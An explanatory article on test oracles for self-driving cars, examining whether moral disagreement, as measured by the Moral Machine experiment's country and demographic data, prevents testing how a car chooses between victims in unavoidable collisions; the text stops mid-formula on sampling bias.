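# Moral disagreement about self-driving cars and the problem of testing their moral behaviour

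## What is a test oracle, and why would a self-driving car need a moral one?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and hardware that drives a vehicle without a human driver. Developers test these systems to find wrong behaviour before it hurts anyone, so they need a way to tell wrong behaviour from right, which software engineers call a test oracle. For most driving, the oracle can be simple. A car fails if it drifts out of its lane or hits a cyclist. In a few crashes, however, the car cannot avoid harm and can only affect who suffers it. People disagree, both between and within countries, about what the car should do then. Software testing, moral philosophy and law share the problem of whether anyone can test a car's behaviour in such a crash without an agreed answer to test against.

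### How a simulated test works

Most of this testing happens in simulators. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) calls simulation the de facto approach because physical tests are slow, expensive and legally restricted. UN News (2026) reported that the first global rules for ADSs require manufacturers to use simulation, along with track tests and real-world trials, to show that their systems are safe and obey traffic law.

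A test begins with a scenario, which describes the road, the other road users and the car's starting state. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one, in which the car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Three numbers define the scenario: the car's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's walking speed. The simulator runs the ADS through the scenario and records what the vehicle does. The oracle takes this record, called the trace, and returns a verdict of pass or fail. *SimFusion* counts a test as failed if, for example, the car collides with something, comes closer than a minimum safe distance, or lets the time left before an impact fall to a critical value.

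In *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write the driving system as a function that takes a scenario *s* and returns a trace π = ADS(*s*). The oracle O then maps that trace to a verdict, O(π).

Testers usually create scenarios with a search program, which varies the numbers in a scenario, keeps the scenarios that came closest to a failure and generates new ones from them. Sorokin and colleagues ran more than 27,000 tests in this way. Nobody can watch that many drives, so the oracle has to be a program too. Its verdict also depends on the simulator. A fast, crude simulator that gives the ADS the exact position of every obstacle can produce a different trace from a detailed one in which the ADS must work from simulated laser scans, and the same oracle may then pass the car in one and fail it in the other. More faithful simulation can, at least in principle,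 resolve this kind of disagreement.

### Where an oracle gets its answers

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the subject, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Formally, it is a partial function from tests to true or false, which means it may give no answer for some tests. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding such a procedure. Sometimes nobody knows the correct output, and sometimes people could work it out but only with prohibitive effort. The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by how they dealt with the problem. It counts 317 on specified oracles, 245 on derived ones, 76 on implicit ones, and 56 on what to do when no automatic oracle exists and a human has to judge.

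A specified oracle checks behaviour against a written statement of what the system should do, such as a speed limit for a car. *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles* (Evans, Soffa and Elbaum, 2020) writes the speed limit as a one-line program that subtracts a point for every moment of the trace at which the car exceeds the limit.

A derived oracle gets its information from somewhere else, such as an older version of the software or a known relation between several outputs, which testers call a metamorphic relation. In an example from Barr and colleagues, a tester who doesn't know the value of *e*^0.3 still knows that *e*^0.3 × *e*^−0.3 must equal 1, so a program that computes exponentials and breaks this relation is faulty. *DeepTest* (2017) applied the idea to driving. If the same road scene gets darker or rain begins to fall, the steering angle should not change much. Testers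 have to set a threshold for how much change to allow, and that threshold affects how many tests count as failures. When Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025) tested one steering model in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, 37.8% of tests exposed a failure with a threshold of 0.01, 22.0% with 0.02 and 7.3% with 0.05.

An implicit oracle detects faults that are obvious without a specification. If the driving software freezes or shuts down mid-trip, the test has failed, whatever the car was supposed to be doing. But Barr and colleagues warn that implicit oracles do not apply in every context, since behaviour that is abnormal in one can be normal in another.

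That leaves the human oracle, a person who watches the behaviour and judges it. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, show why testers still want one. A common automatic oracle checks only whether the car stays in its lane, so a simulated car that ignored a red light passed. People notice the red light, but their standard also varies. When the researchers had 50 people watch test drives, mostly in virtual reality, and rate how safe they seemed, the ratings shifted with the complexity of the scene and with whether participants could control the car's speed.

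Oracles can give different results even when no moral question is involved. Evans and colleagues ranked 474 student-built driving programs with three existing oracles: a course's grading rubric, the scoring rules of a driving competition, and the checks in Baidu's open-source driving software. Only one pair of rankings correlated strongly, and the other two correlated moderately. Each oracle used different criteria for good driving. Liu and colleagues call autonomous vehicles "untestable systems" because nobody can say what the right output is for every situation a car may meet.

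### Why "no collision" usually works, and where it stops

The collision rule looks attractive because a program can detect contact in a trace without any judgement, and almost everyone already agrees that contact is bad. This puts the rule close to an implicit oracle. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses the rule in its simplest form, where a test fails if there is a collision and passes otherwise.

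The rule works because in an ordinary test the car could have braked earlier or kept a longer gap, so a collision points to a defect that engineers can look for. A collision the car could not have avoided is much weaker evidence of a defect. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, object that a plain collision count lumps together crashes the system should have avoided and crashes that no reasonable driver could have prevented. They instead compare the system with the "careful and competent" human driver described in UN Regulation No. 157, an international rule on automated driving. A collision counts against the ADS only if that driver would have avoided it in the same situation.

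Other testers draw the line with physics. Ghazal and colleagues call a collision avoidable if, at some instant in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance,

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*) + 1.5 metres,

where *v* is the speed and *a* a deceleration of 6.5 m/s². They admit that they chose these values themselves and took them from no external standard. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) goes by the sensors instead: a collision is avoidable if the camera and the laser scanner both detected the other road user in at least 90% of the 60 frames before impact. The study drops runs with unavoidable collisions from its analysis.

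Even "avoidable" has no single meaning. Xiao and colleagues checked their generated collisions against three models of how a competent driver would respond, and found that the driver would have avoided 88.7%, 79.7% or 97.1% of them, depending on the model. But all these criteria only help decide whether to blame the car for crashing, and don't consider whom it hit.

Tang and colleagues describe a car that cannot stop in time but can still steer. It can go straight and hit two pedestrians on a crossing, or swerve and endanger its own two passengers. As an illustration, suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the pedestrians are 10 metres away, and there is a concrete wall to the side. Braking at 6.5 m/s², the car needs almost 15 metres to stop, even without the safety margin, and would reach the pedestrians at a little under 30 km/h. Braking harder, at 8 m/s², it still needs about 12 metres.

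Under the collision rule, the car fails whether it goes straight on or into the wall, because both end in a collision. Every trace the car could produce gets the same result, so the rule cannot distinguish between its choices. Throwing the test out, as testers normally do, leaves the car's choice unexamined. Counting the victims does not help either, because there are two on each side. A tester can distinguish between the choices by adding a rule such as "protect people outside the car first" or "protect the passengers first", but adding either rule answers a moral question and so makes the oracle a moral one.

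People can build in such an answer without intending to. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, always classifies contact with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, as the car's fault. This is probably just a sensible convention for ordinary traffic. In the case above, it would count against driving straight on, regardless of how the alternative affects the passengers.

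An unavoidable-collision scenario here means a test situation in which every available manoeuvre harms someone and the vehicle can only affect who is harmed. This is a narrower category than crashes that braking cannot prevent. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts obstacles into a car's path to see whether driving models react, found that with half a second's warning even emergency braking could not prevent 22% of the collisions in one dataset and 28% in another. Researchers placed those obstacles deliberately, and steering might have saved everyone in some of the cases, so the figures don't measure how often real cars face a choice between victims. Tang and colleagues accept that the probability is low and argue that such situations will still occur with enough vehicles on the road, but they don't estimate the rate.

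### The claim that no moral principle is universal

A moral oracle needs principles to check a car's behaviour against, but Tang and colleagues write that "there are no universally accepted moral principles for ADSs". They hold that moral principles depend on cultural background, and also on age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, citing the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected millions of people's choices about crashes of this kind. They argue that this is a serious obstacle to designing a test oracle, and their abstract calls testing the morality of an ADS "nearly impossible". They still attempt it, using a handful of principles that they consider widely shared. In their example of the disagreement, the passengers of the car above may well think that saving their own lives is the moral choice, while others may give priority to the pedestrians, who are on a crossing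 and obeying the traffic rules.

The argument has an empirical part and a conceptual part. The empirical part is how strongly culture or income shifts people's judgements, which surveys can measure. The size of the shift matters because a tester can accommodate a gap of a few percentage points much more easily than a reversal. The conceptual part depends on the meaning of "universal", a word Tang and colleagues use loosely. At one point they write that "there are no universal moral principles", by which they mean that individuals and countries may differ in their ethical preferences. Elsewhere they say that no principle is universally *accepted*. These are different claims, and a principle can be universal in at least three ways.

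One standard for a moral principle is that everyone can accept it. Whether a principle meets this standard is a fact about people's opinions, so evidence about those opinions can settle it. Taken strictly, the standard is hopeless, because one dissenter is enough to defeat any principle. In practice, people who appeal to it mean that nearly everyone agrees, and then someone has to say how much agreement is enough.

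A moral claim can be true for everyone, whether or not they accept it. If slavery is wrong in this sense, it was wrong even in societies that approved of it. Barr and colleagues describe a similar idea in software testing, a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and they measure real oracles against it. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. They add that, outside trivial cases, nobody can know the ground truth. They also allow for another view, on which a human judge is correct by definition, so correctness is subjective. Two people who disagree about the swerving car cannot both be right on the first view, but they can on the second, which leaves the tester of a moral oracle with two ground truths.

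Alternatively, an authority can set the standard for everyone in its jurisdiction. The UN rules require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News, and where they apply, they bind even manufacturers who find that standard too strict or too lax. *AutoMT* (2025) draws its test relations from German and Californian traffic rules, so what counts as correct can change with the region. A fixed standard does not always supply an oracle. When the UN rules were still in draft, the Japanese co-chair of the group behind them explained that they relied more on safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. The competent-driver standard also does not specify which of two harms such a driver should choose.

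A principle's truth, authority and acceptance are separate properties, and none guarantees another. Drivers disagree about whether a speed limit is right, but testers can still fail a car that breaks it, because the oracle needs only the posted limit. Moral disagreement therefore directly shows only that not everyone accepts a principle. To conclude that no moral oracle is possible, one must also claim that such an oracle needs acceptance and that neither truth nor authority could replace it.

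## How do moral judgements about self-driving cars differ between countries?

The Moral Machine, which Tang and colleagues cite as evidence of moral disagreement, is a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. It went online in June 2016, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each decision expresses a moral preference, meaning what a person says a car should do in a given case, rather than a moral principle about what cars ought to do in general.

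### How the Moral Machine works

A visitor sees two pictures of the same crash, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves. Each picture shows who would die. The visitor is asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on the outcome they think is better. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

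Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six attributes, two for each: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or overweight people, and people of high or low social status. The thirteenth is entirely random. Every dilemma also varies three other attributes: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together, the nine attributes allow about 26 million possible dilemmas. Age, gender, fitness and status are called personal features because they describe who a victim is, while the number of characters and the choice between staying and swerving are called structural features because they describe the situation.

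To isolate one attribute, the website matches the two sides on the others. In an age dilemma, the groups are equally large, and each person on one side is matched with an older or younger person of the same sex on the other. In a dilemma about numbers, the larger group contains the same characters as the smaller one, plus one to four more, so saving the larger group is an easy choice. Users never have to choose between two pensioners and one child in these dilemmas, for example, so their answers show that they prefer to save more lives when nothing else is at stake, but not how much they would give up to do so.

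### Measuring a preference

With so many possible dilemmas, hardly any two visitors answer the same ones. Awad and colleagues therefore summarise the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the difference in the probability of being spared that one attribute makes, averaged over all other attributes. For age,

AMCE = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old).

The preference for sparing younger people is how often respondents spared the younger side in the age dilemmas minus how often they spared the older side. The website assigns the other attributes at random, so over many dilemmas the younger side is inside the car, or crossing illegally, about as often as the older side, and the effects of these attributes cancel out.

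The worldwide AMCE for age is 0.49. This does not mean that people spared the young 49% of the time. Every age dilemma has a younger and an older side, and the respondent has to spare exactly one of them. If *p* is the share of choices that spare the younger side, the older side gets 1 − *p*, so

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, and *p* = (1 + 0.49)/2 = 0.745.

Respondents spared the younger side in about 75% of their choices. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split, and an AMCE of 1 would mean that every respondent always spared the younger side.

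A figure of 0.49 can arise in different ways. Half of the respondents might always spare the young while the other half choose at random, or everyone might spare the young three times out of four. Someone who spares the older people may still care about age, for example if the older people were crossing legally and the younger ones were not.

### Worldwide preferences

Respondents most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. They had moderate preferences for sparing people who cross legally over jaywalkers, and executives over homeless people. Their preferences for fit people over overweight people, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers were weaker. The weakest preference was for staying on course. Its AMCE was 0.06, so respondents chose not to have the car swerve in only 53% of cases.

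Awad and colleagues also used the random dilemmas to compare individual characters with an ordinary adult. Replacing a lone adult with a girl raised the probability of being spared by 0.15, and replacing the adult with a cat lowered it by 0.16. Respondents most often spared a baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. A criminal ranked below a dog and just above a cat.

Awad and colleagues suggest starting a discussion of universal machine ethics from the three strongest preferences, but do not claim that policymakers must adopt them. One of these, the preference for sparing the young, conflicts with official German guidelines, which forbid distinctions by age.

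### Western, Eastern and Southern countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The smallest sample had 101 people and the largest 448,125. They then standardised each AMCE by subtracting its average over all countries and dividing by its standard deviation, so that each country became a point with nine coordinates. A clustering program starts with each country as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups, until all the countries are joined in one tree. Near the top, the tree has three main branches, which Awad and colleagues call moral clusters.

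The cluster names match geography only loosely. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and several territories once under French rule.

Respondents in the Eastern cluster of countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the old than those elsewhere, and a weaker preference for sparing people of high status. Respondents in the Southern cluster had stronger preferences than those elsewhere for sparing the young, people of high status, women and fit people, but a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Those in the Western cluster had a stronger preference for keeping the car on course. The three clusters differed little in how strongly they preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers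 and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

Some evidence suggests that the clusters reflect culture. Awad and colleagues divided the same tree into nine clusters and compared them with the nine cultural groups of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries according to their people's values. About 59% of the countries belonged to the largest cultural group in their cluster, far more than when the researchers assigned countries to clusters at random. Language does not seem to explain the pattern, because much the same clusters appeared among respondents who looked only at the pictures. But some of the nine clusters are hard to explain by culture, such as those that put Vietnam and Tunisia with the United Kingdom and the United States, Brazil with Poland and Russia, and France with Hungary and Morocco.

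The method also magnifies small differences between countries. Countries' AMCEs for staying on course differ by at most about 0.1, while those for sparing humans differ by up to about 0.4, but standardisation gives both attributes the same influence on the clusters. Two countries can therefore end up in different clusters partly because of differences that would hardly change anyone's choices.

### Mostly differences in strength

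The coordinates used for clustering show only whether a country's preference is stronger or weaker than average, so a country with a below-average preference for the young can still prefer the young. The original AMCEs, whose approximate ranges are given below, make this easier to see. Most of the ranges come from the scatter plots that Awad and colleagues published with their paper. The last column converts each AMCE into a share of choices with the formula above.

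| Preference | Range of country AMCEs | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.37 to 0.6 | 69% to 80% |
| Young over old | 0.32 to 0.64 | 66% to 82% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| High over low status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Fit over overweight | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
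| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying over swerving | 0 to 0.1 | 50% to 55% |

No country comes near an even split on the strong preferences. Ng and Kasneci (2026) checked the published data in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* and found that respondents in all 130 countries favoured the larger group, the young and people of high status. A reversal is possible only where the preference is weak. Awad and colleagues found a preference for women in "nearly all countries", so there may be a few exceptions.

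Chance probably accounts for part of the spread. In a country with 101 respondents who each play one session, the estimate for age depends on about 200 choices. If three quarters of these spare the young, the standard error of the AMCE is about 0.06, so the estimate could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. Small samples may partly explain why some countries are at the extremes of the table. Ng and Kasneci report the highest AMCE for sparing the young, 0.64, in Guernsey, a small island territory.

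Readers who look up a country on the Moral Machine's results website don't see these AMCEs. The site shows a normalised score instead, which Ng and Kasneci reconstruct as

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE),

with the lowest and highest taken from a list of 117 countries. The country with the weakest preference always gets 0.00 and the one with the strongest always gets 1.00, however close together they are. For sparing more characters, Japan scores 0.00, China 0.21, Mexico 0.53 and the United States 0.68. It is easy to take Japan's zero for indifference to the number of deaths. In fact Japan's AMCE is 0.374, so its respondents spared the larger group in about 69% of their choices. If the highest AMCE is about 0.6, as the scatter plots suggest, the American figure is about 76%. A gap that looks like two thirds of the scale amounts to seven or eight choices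 in a hundred.

The scores also depend on which countries are in the list. When Ng and Kasneci recalculated the age scores with all 130 countries, some moved by as much as 0.12. Almost all of the change came from adding Guernsey and Réunion, which the website had apparently left out. A score of 0.50 in Ng and Kasneci's formula is the midpoint between the two extremes. They describe it as the median country, but most countries could lie on one side of it.

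People in two countries can share the same preferences but choose differently when those preferences conflict, because the preferences differ in strength. Suppose a car must hit either one child or two pensioners and, for simplicity, that people decide by adding up weights. In one country they give youth a weight of 5 and an extra life a weight of 4, so they save the child. In another they give youth a weight of 3 and an extra life the same 4, so they save the pensioners. Both countries prefer to save the young and to save more people, but they disagree about this crash. The table shows agreement on each preference separately, so it is weaker evidence of agreement about cases that combine them.

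People within a country disagree even on questions where countries largely agree, such as whether a self-driving car should spare the larger group. The share of choices favouring the larger group differs by about 11 percentage points between the highest and lowest countries. Depending on the country, 20% to 31% of choices favoured the smaller group, though some of these choices reflect other details of the dilemma, such as who was crossing legally.

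### What the differences correlate with

Awad and colleagues compared the country results with existing measures of culture, wealth and institutions. They used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two measures put the countries in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way.

| Measure of the country | What rises with it | ρ | Countries |
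|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Preference for sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Preference for sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Preference for people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per person | Preference for people who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | Preference for people of high status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Preference for women | 0.29 | 104 |
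| Cultural distance from the US | Difference from US answers on all nine attributes | 0.49 | 72 |

Awad and colleagues consider the results for individualism the most important because they involve two of the three strongest preferences. Individualist cultures stress the value of each person, which may be why their members have a stronger preference for saving more lives. Collectivist cultures put more emphasis on respect for older people, which fits their weaker preference for saving the young. People in countries with weak institutions may judge jaywalking less harshly because they see others break rules more often and with fewer consequences.

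These explanations are plausible, but the correlations are modest. A ρ of 0.30 means that one ranking accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other, and a ρ of 0.50 means 25%. The practical effect can be even smaller. Awad and colleagues report that an increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law goes with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in the preference for people who cross legally, which is less than two in a hundred choices when the AMCE is converted into a share of choices.

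Awad and colleagues do not claim to have found causes, and one of their results supports this caution. They measured how much each country's population differs from that of the United States in neutral genes, which have no effect on behaviour and only indicate how long ago two populations separated. This genetic distance had a correlation of 0.58 with the difference in Moral Machine answers, higher than any correlation in the table. Since neutral genes cannot produce moral preferences, the correlation must come from other things that related populations share, such as history or religion. The correlations with individualism and the rule of law could also be due to something else.

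The link with inequality could also come from who took part. Awad and colleagues point out that people of high status are overrepresented among their respondents, especially in unequal countries. Wealthy respondents who favour characters like themselves could produce the correlation even if the rest of the population felt differently.

### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The same website had a "Classic" mode without any cars. It presented three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In *Switch*, a man can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. *Loop* is similar, but the side track leads back to the five, who survive only because the one person's body stops the trolley. In *Footbridge*, the man has to push a large person off a bridge to block the trolley. The one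 person's death is a side effect in Switch and the means of saving the others in Footbridge, which also requires force. People often disagree about which description fits Loop.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 responses to these dilemmas in ten languages. The analysis included only people who had answered all three dilemmas, and only countries with at least 200 such people. Averaged over countries, 81% of respondents accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Earlier evidence had been weaker, especially for the small difference between Switch and Loop. A previous project had found a statistically significant difference in only 11 of 19 countries, probably because many of its samples were small.

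Awad and colleagues conclude that basic features of human thinking probably explain the order better than cultural norms do. The gap between Switch and Loop supports this, since it settled at about the same size in countries with large samples. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied between countries regardless of sample size, which suggests cultural influence.

Acceptance rates also varied between countries. In Switch, most people accept the sacrifice almost everywhere, so countries again differ in how strong that majority is. In Footbridge, acceptance averaged 51% and varied widely, so the majority must approve of pushing in some countries and disapprove in others. When opinion is almost evenly divided, a moderate cultural difference is enough to reverse the majority.

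To explain the variation, Awad and colleagues focused on relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, it had a correlation of 0.67 with accepting the sacrifice in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge, and the link remained after they controlled for individualism, income and religiosity. In earlier experiments, people trusted someone less if that person endorsed such sacrifices. Awad and colleagues suggest that looking untrustworthy is harmful where friends are hard to replace, so people there may avoid expressing this opinion or even holding it. But the experiments took place in Western societies with high mobility, so it is still an assumption that the opinion damages a person's reputation elsewhere.

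These data are also a reason to distrust comparisons between just two countries. Much earlier research compared the United States with China or Japan and concluded that Eastern respondents are less willing to sacrifice one person for several. Awad and colleagues found the same contrast. But American respondents were among the most willing in the West, while Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in the East. The earlier studies may therefore have exaggerated the gap between East and West.

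The trolley results come from the same website as the Moral Machine, so they are not an independent check on it. The site's visitors were far from representative of their countries. The trolley results also concern what a person should do, and people may judge a car by a different standard.

### Trust in the United States, Mexico and China

Moral preferences could also affect whether people trust a car that follows a particular rule. Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden (2026), in *Trust in Moral Machines*, tested this in the United States, Mexico and China, one country from each cluster. They recruited 300 people in each country and randomly assigned each person one of eight descriptions of a car. The car was either fully autonomous or partly automated with a human supervising. Its software either protected its passengers or followed a utilitarian rule of minimising total harm. The description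 also presented accidents as either mild or severe. Participants then rated, among other things, how much they trusted the car to perform well.

In all three countries, the effect of each factor depended on the other two. In the United States and Mexico, the utilitarian rule increased the trust advantage of the fully autonomous car over the partly automated one when accidents were severe. In China, the rule increased this advantage only when accidents were mild, and it reduced trust when they were severe. Advertising the same rule everywhere could therefore increase trust in one country and reduce it in another.

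This is a reversal, whereas the Moral Machine found mostly differences of degree. The two results are compatible because Teychenié and colleagues measured trust in a car's performance, and someone can approve of a rule without trusting a machine to carry it out. The finding also needs to be replicated, because the 300 people in each country were spread over eight versions. Only 37 or 38 of them read each version, which is few for detecting how three factors work together. One country is also a small sample of a cluster, particularly as China and the United States were near opposite ends in the trolley study. Mexico, the Southern country, showed the same pattern as the United States, so belonging to different moral clusters did not lead to different reactions here.

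## How much do age, education, gender, income, politics and religion change the judgements?

In every country in the Moral Machine data, a sizeable minority of choices went against the majority, even on whether to save more people. Some of this disagreement could reflect demographic differences. Tang and colleagues list six personal traits as influences on moral principles. The only evidence they cite is the Moral Machine experiment, whose visitor survey asked about the same six traits.

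The respondent's age and gender are easy to confuse with those of the possible victims. If male and female respondents favour women equally, the victim's gender may have a large effect on the judgements while the respondent's gender has none. The respondent's gender has an effect if, for example, female respondents spare women more often than male respondents do. Likewise, the worldwide average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.49 for age is the difference between young and old victims in the probability of being spared, so it is no evidence that young and old respondents disagree.

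### The survey and the regressions

In October 2016, four months after the launch, Awad and colleagues added an optional survey after each session, which 492,921 people filled in. For each trait, the researchers picked two contrasting groups and calculated the nine AMCEs for each.

| Trait of the respondent | Groups compared |
|---|---|
| Age | Youngest quarter and oldest quarter |
| Education | High school, vocational training or less, and graduate degree |
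| Gender | Men and women |
| Income | Under $10,000 a year and over $80,000 |
| Politics | Most conservative quarter and most progressive quarter |
| Religion | Least religious quarter and most religious quarter |

All 108 AMCEs, one for each of the nine preferences in each of the twelve groups, were positive. This means that every group, on average, preferred the same side as the world as a whole in all nine.

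The size of the gaps is harder to interpret because the traits go together. Female respondents were more likely to be young, for example, so a gap between men and women could partly be a gap between age groups. Awad and colleagues therefore ran a regression for each preference with all six traits in it. The outcome is 1 if the respondent chose the side that most people prefer and 0 otherwise. For sparing women, the regression has the form

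P(respondent spares the women) = *b*₀ + *b*₁·male + *b*₂·age + *b*₃·college + *b*₄·income + *b*₅·politics + *b*₆·religiosity + details of the dilemma.

The coefficient *b*₁ estimates how much men differ from women who are like them in the other five respects. Age, income, politics and religiosity are standardised, so their coefficients give the effect of one standard deviation. The survey recorded income in brackets, so the researchers used the midpoint of each bracket. For the open-ended top bracket they used $150,000, the average income above $100,000 if high incomes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3.

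All the coefficients for respondents' traits were below 0.1. Awad and colleagues single out two of them. Men were 0.06 less inclined to spare women, and respondents who were one standard deviation more religious were 0.09 more inclined to spare humans over pets.

### What a coefficient of 0.06 means

The accepted manuscript gives the gender effect as "0.06 percentage point", and in the published article Awad and colleagues give it as 0.06%. These units cannot be right. They would mean that men and women differ in 6 choices out of 10,000, but the outcome is either 0 or 1, so a coefficient of 0.06 means 6 choices in 100. Each session also contains two gender dilemmas, so the survey respondents made about a million choices between women and men, which gives the gap between male and female respondents a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. A gap of 0.06 percentage points would be smaller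 than its own standard error, too small to report as one of the most notable effects.

The coefficients in these regressions are also on a different scale from AMCEs. Any change in the share of choices changes the AMCE by twice as much, so a gap of 6 percentage points in the share is a gap of 0.12 in the AMCE. For example, a group whose AMCE for age is 0.43 instead of 0.49 spares the young in 71.5% of its choices instead of 74.5%.

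Such a change reverses a majority only when opinion is almost evenly split. The worldwide AMCE for staying on course is 0.06, so a group 0.06 lower would be evenly split. The gender gap of 6 points can have a slightly larger effect. Suppose that 52% of choices in some country favour women over men and that half the respondents are men. Women then spare women in 55% of their choices and men do so in 49%, so the two groups have opposite majorities. If the national figure is 60%, the groups are at 63% and 57%, and both favour women. National figures for this preference run from about 50% to 65%, so opposite majorities are possible only in countries near the bottom of the range.

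A respondent's gender also hardly helps to predict their answer. If 70% of respondents are men, and men's and women's answers differ by 6 percentage points, gender accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in choices between saving women and saving men. Other details of the dilemmas explain some of the rest, but much of the disagreement must be between people of the same gender.

Small effects can add up. If three traits each shift the share by 4 points in the same direction, people with all three differ from people with none by 12 points. That could reverse a majority of 55%, but not one of 75%. Awad and colleagues split their respondents by one trait at a time, so the 108 positive AMCEs don't rule out a reversal among, say, older religious women in one country.

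### The six traits one by one

**Gender.** Both men and women preferred to spare women, and women did so more strongly. In an earlier draft of the paper, Awad and colleagues also reported that men's preference for sparing humans over pets was 0.09 stronger than women's, but they left this out of the published text. The preference for humans is so strong that, even with this 9-point gap, both men and women preferred to spare humans.

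**Age.** Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, reused the survey data to measure how far apart two groups are on all nine preferences together. They took the difference between the groups on each AMCE, squared the nine differences, added them up and took the square root. Age and gender gave the largest distances, larger than the one between Eastern and Western countries. (The last comparison uses an average for each region, which hides the differences between countries within it.)

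Awad and colleagues do not mention age among their most notable effects, probably because they report the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in age. Kim and colleagues instead compared the youngest quarter with the oldest, which are usually more than two standard deviations apart. By their cut-offs, the younger group ends at 21 and the older group starts at only 32, so a survey of teenagers and pensioners might find a larger gap.

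**Religion.** According to the earlier draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in religiosity went with a 0.09 greater inclination to spare humans, 0.08 less to spare people crossing legally, 0.06 more to spare pedestrians and 0.06 less to spare fit people. The effect of religiosity is probably smaller than these printed coefficients suggest. The most and least religious quarters should be at least two standard deviations apart, so they would differ by 18 points or more on sparing humans, which is 0.36 in the AMCE. Religion would then divide respondents more than gender does, but Kim and colleagues found the opposite. Only the regressions adjust for the other traits, not the group comparison, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a discrepancy.

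**Politics.** Conservative and progressive respondents differed only slightly. Many people placed themselves near the middle of the political scale, which may have narrowed the gap between the outer quarters. Awad and colleagues also warn that people always took the survey after the dilemmas, so their choices could have affected how they described their political and religious views. This is much less likely for age or income.

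Kim and colleagues mainly studied whether language models imitate these groups correctly, and on politics the models did not. When the researchers told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to answer as a conservative or as a progressive, the two sets of answers were 0.48 apart, much further than those of real conservatives and progressives. As a progressive, the model even reversed the usual preference for people of high status. Using such a model in place of survey respondents would therefore exaggerate their political disagreement.

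The distances for education and income were smaller than those for age and gender, and neither reversed a preference. The income result is difficult to interpret because the regressions pool respondents from all countries, and the variables that Awad and colleagues list do not include country. An income below $10,000 could belong to a student in Germany or a full-time worker in a much poorer country.

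These results support Tang and colleagues' statement that demographic factors influence moral judgements, but not the idea that this influence is a serious obstacle to designing an oracle. Awad and colleagues describe the individual variations as "theoretically important, but not essential information for policymakers". Kim and colleagues write that age and gender "strongly influence" human decisions, but they also report that human preferences varied little between groups and never changed direction. "Strongly" can therefore only mean that these two traits mattered more than the others.

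### A young, male and educated sample

Even small demographic effects can bias an average when some groups are overrepresented. About 70% of the survey respondents were men and 28% were women. Most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. A majority reported an income below $5,000 a year, which suggests many were students.

The bias from one trait depends on how overrepresented a group is and on how much its answers differ:

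bias = (group's share of the sample − group's share of the population) × gap between the groups.

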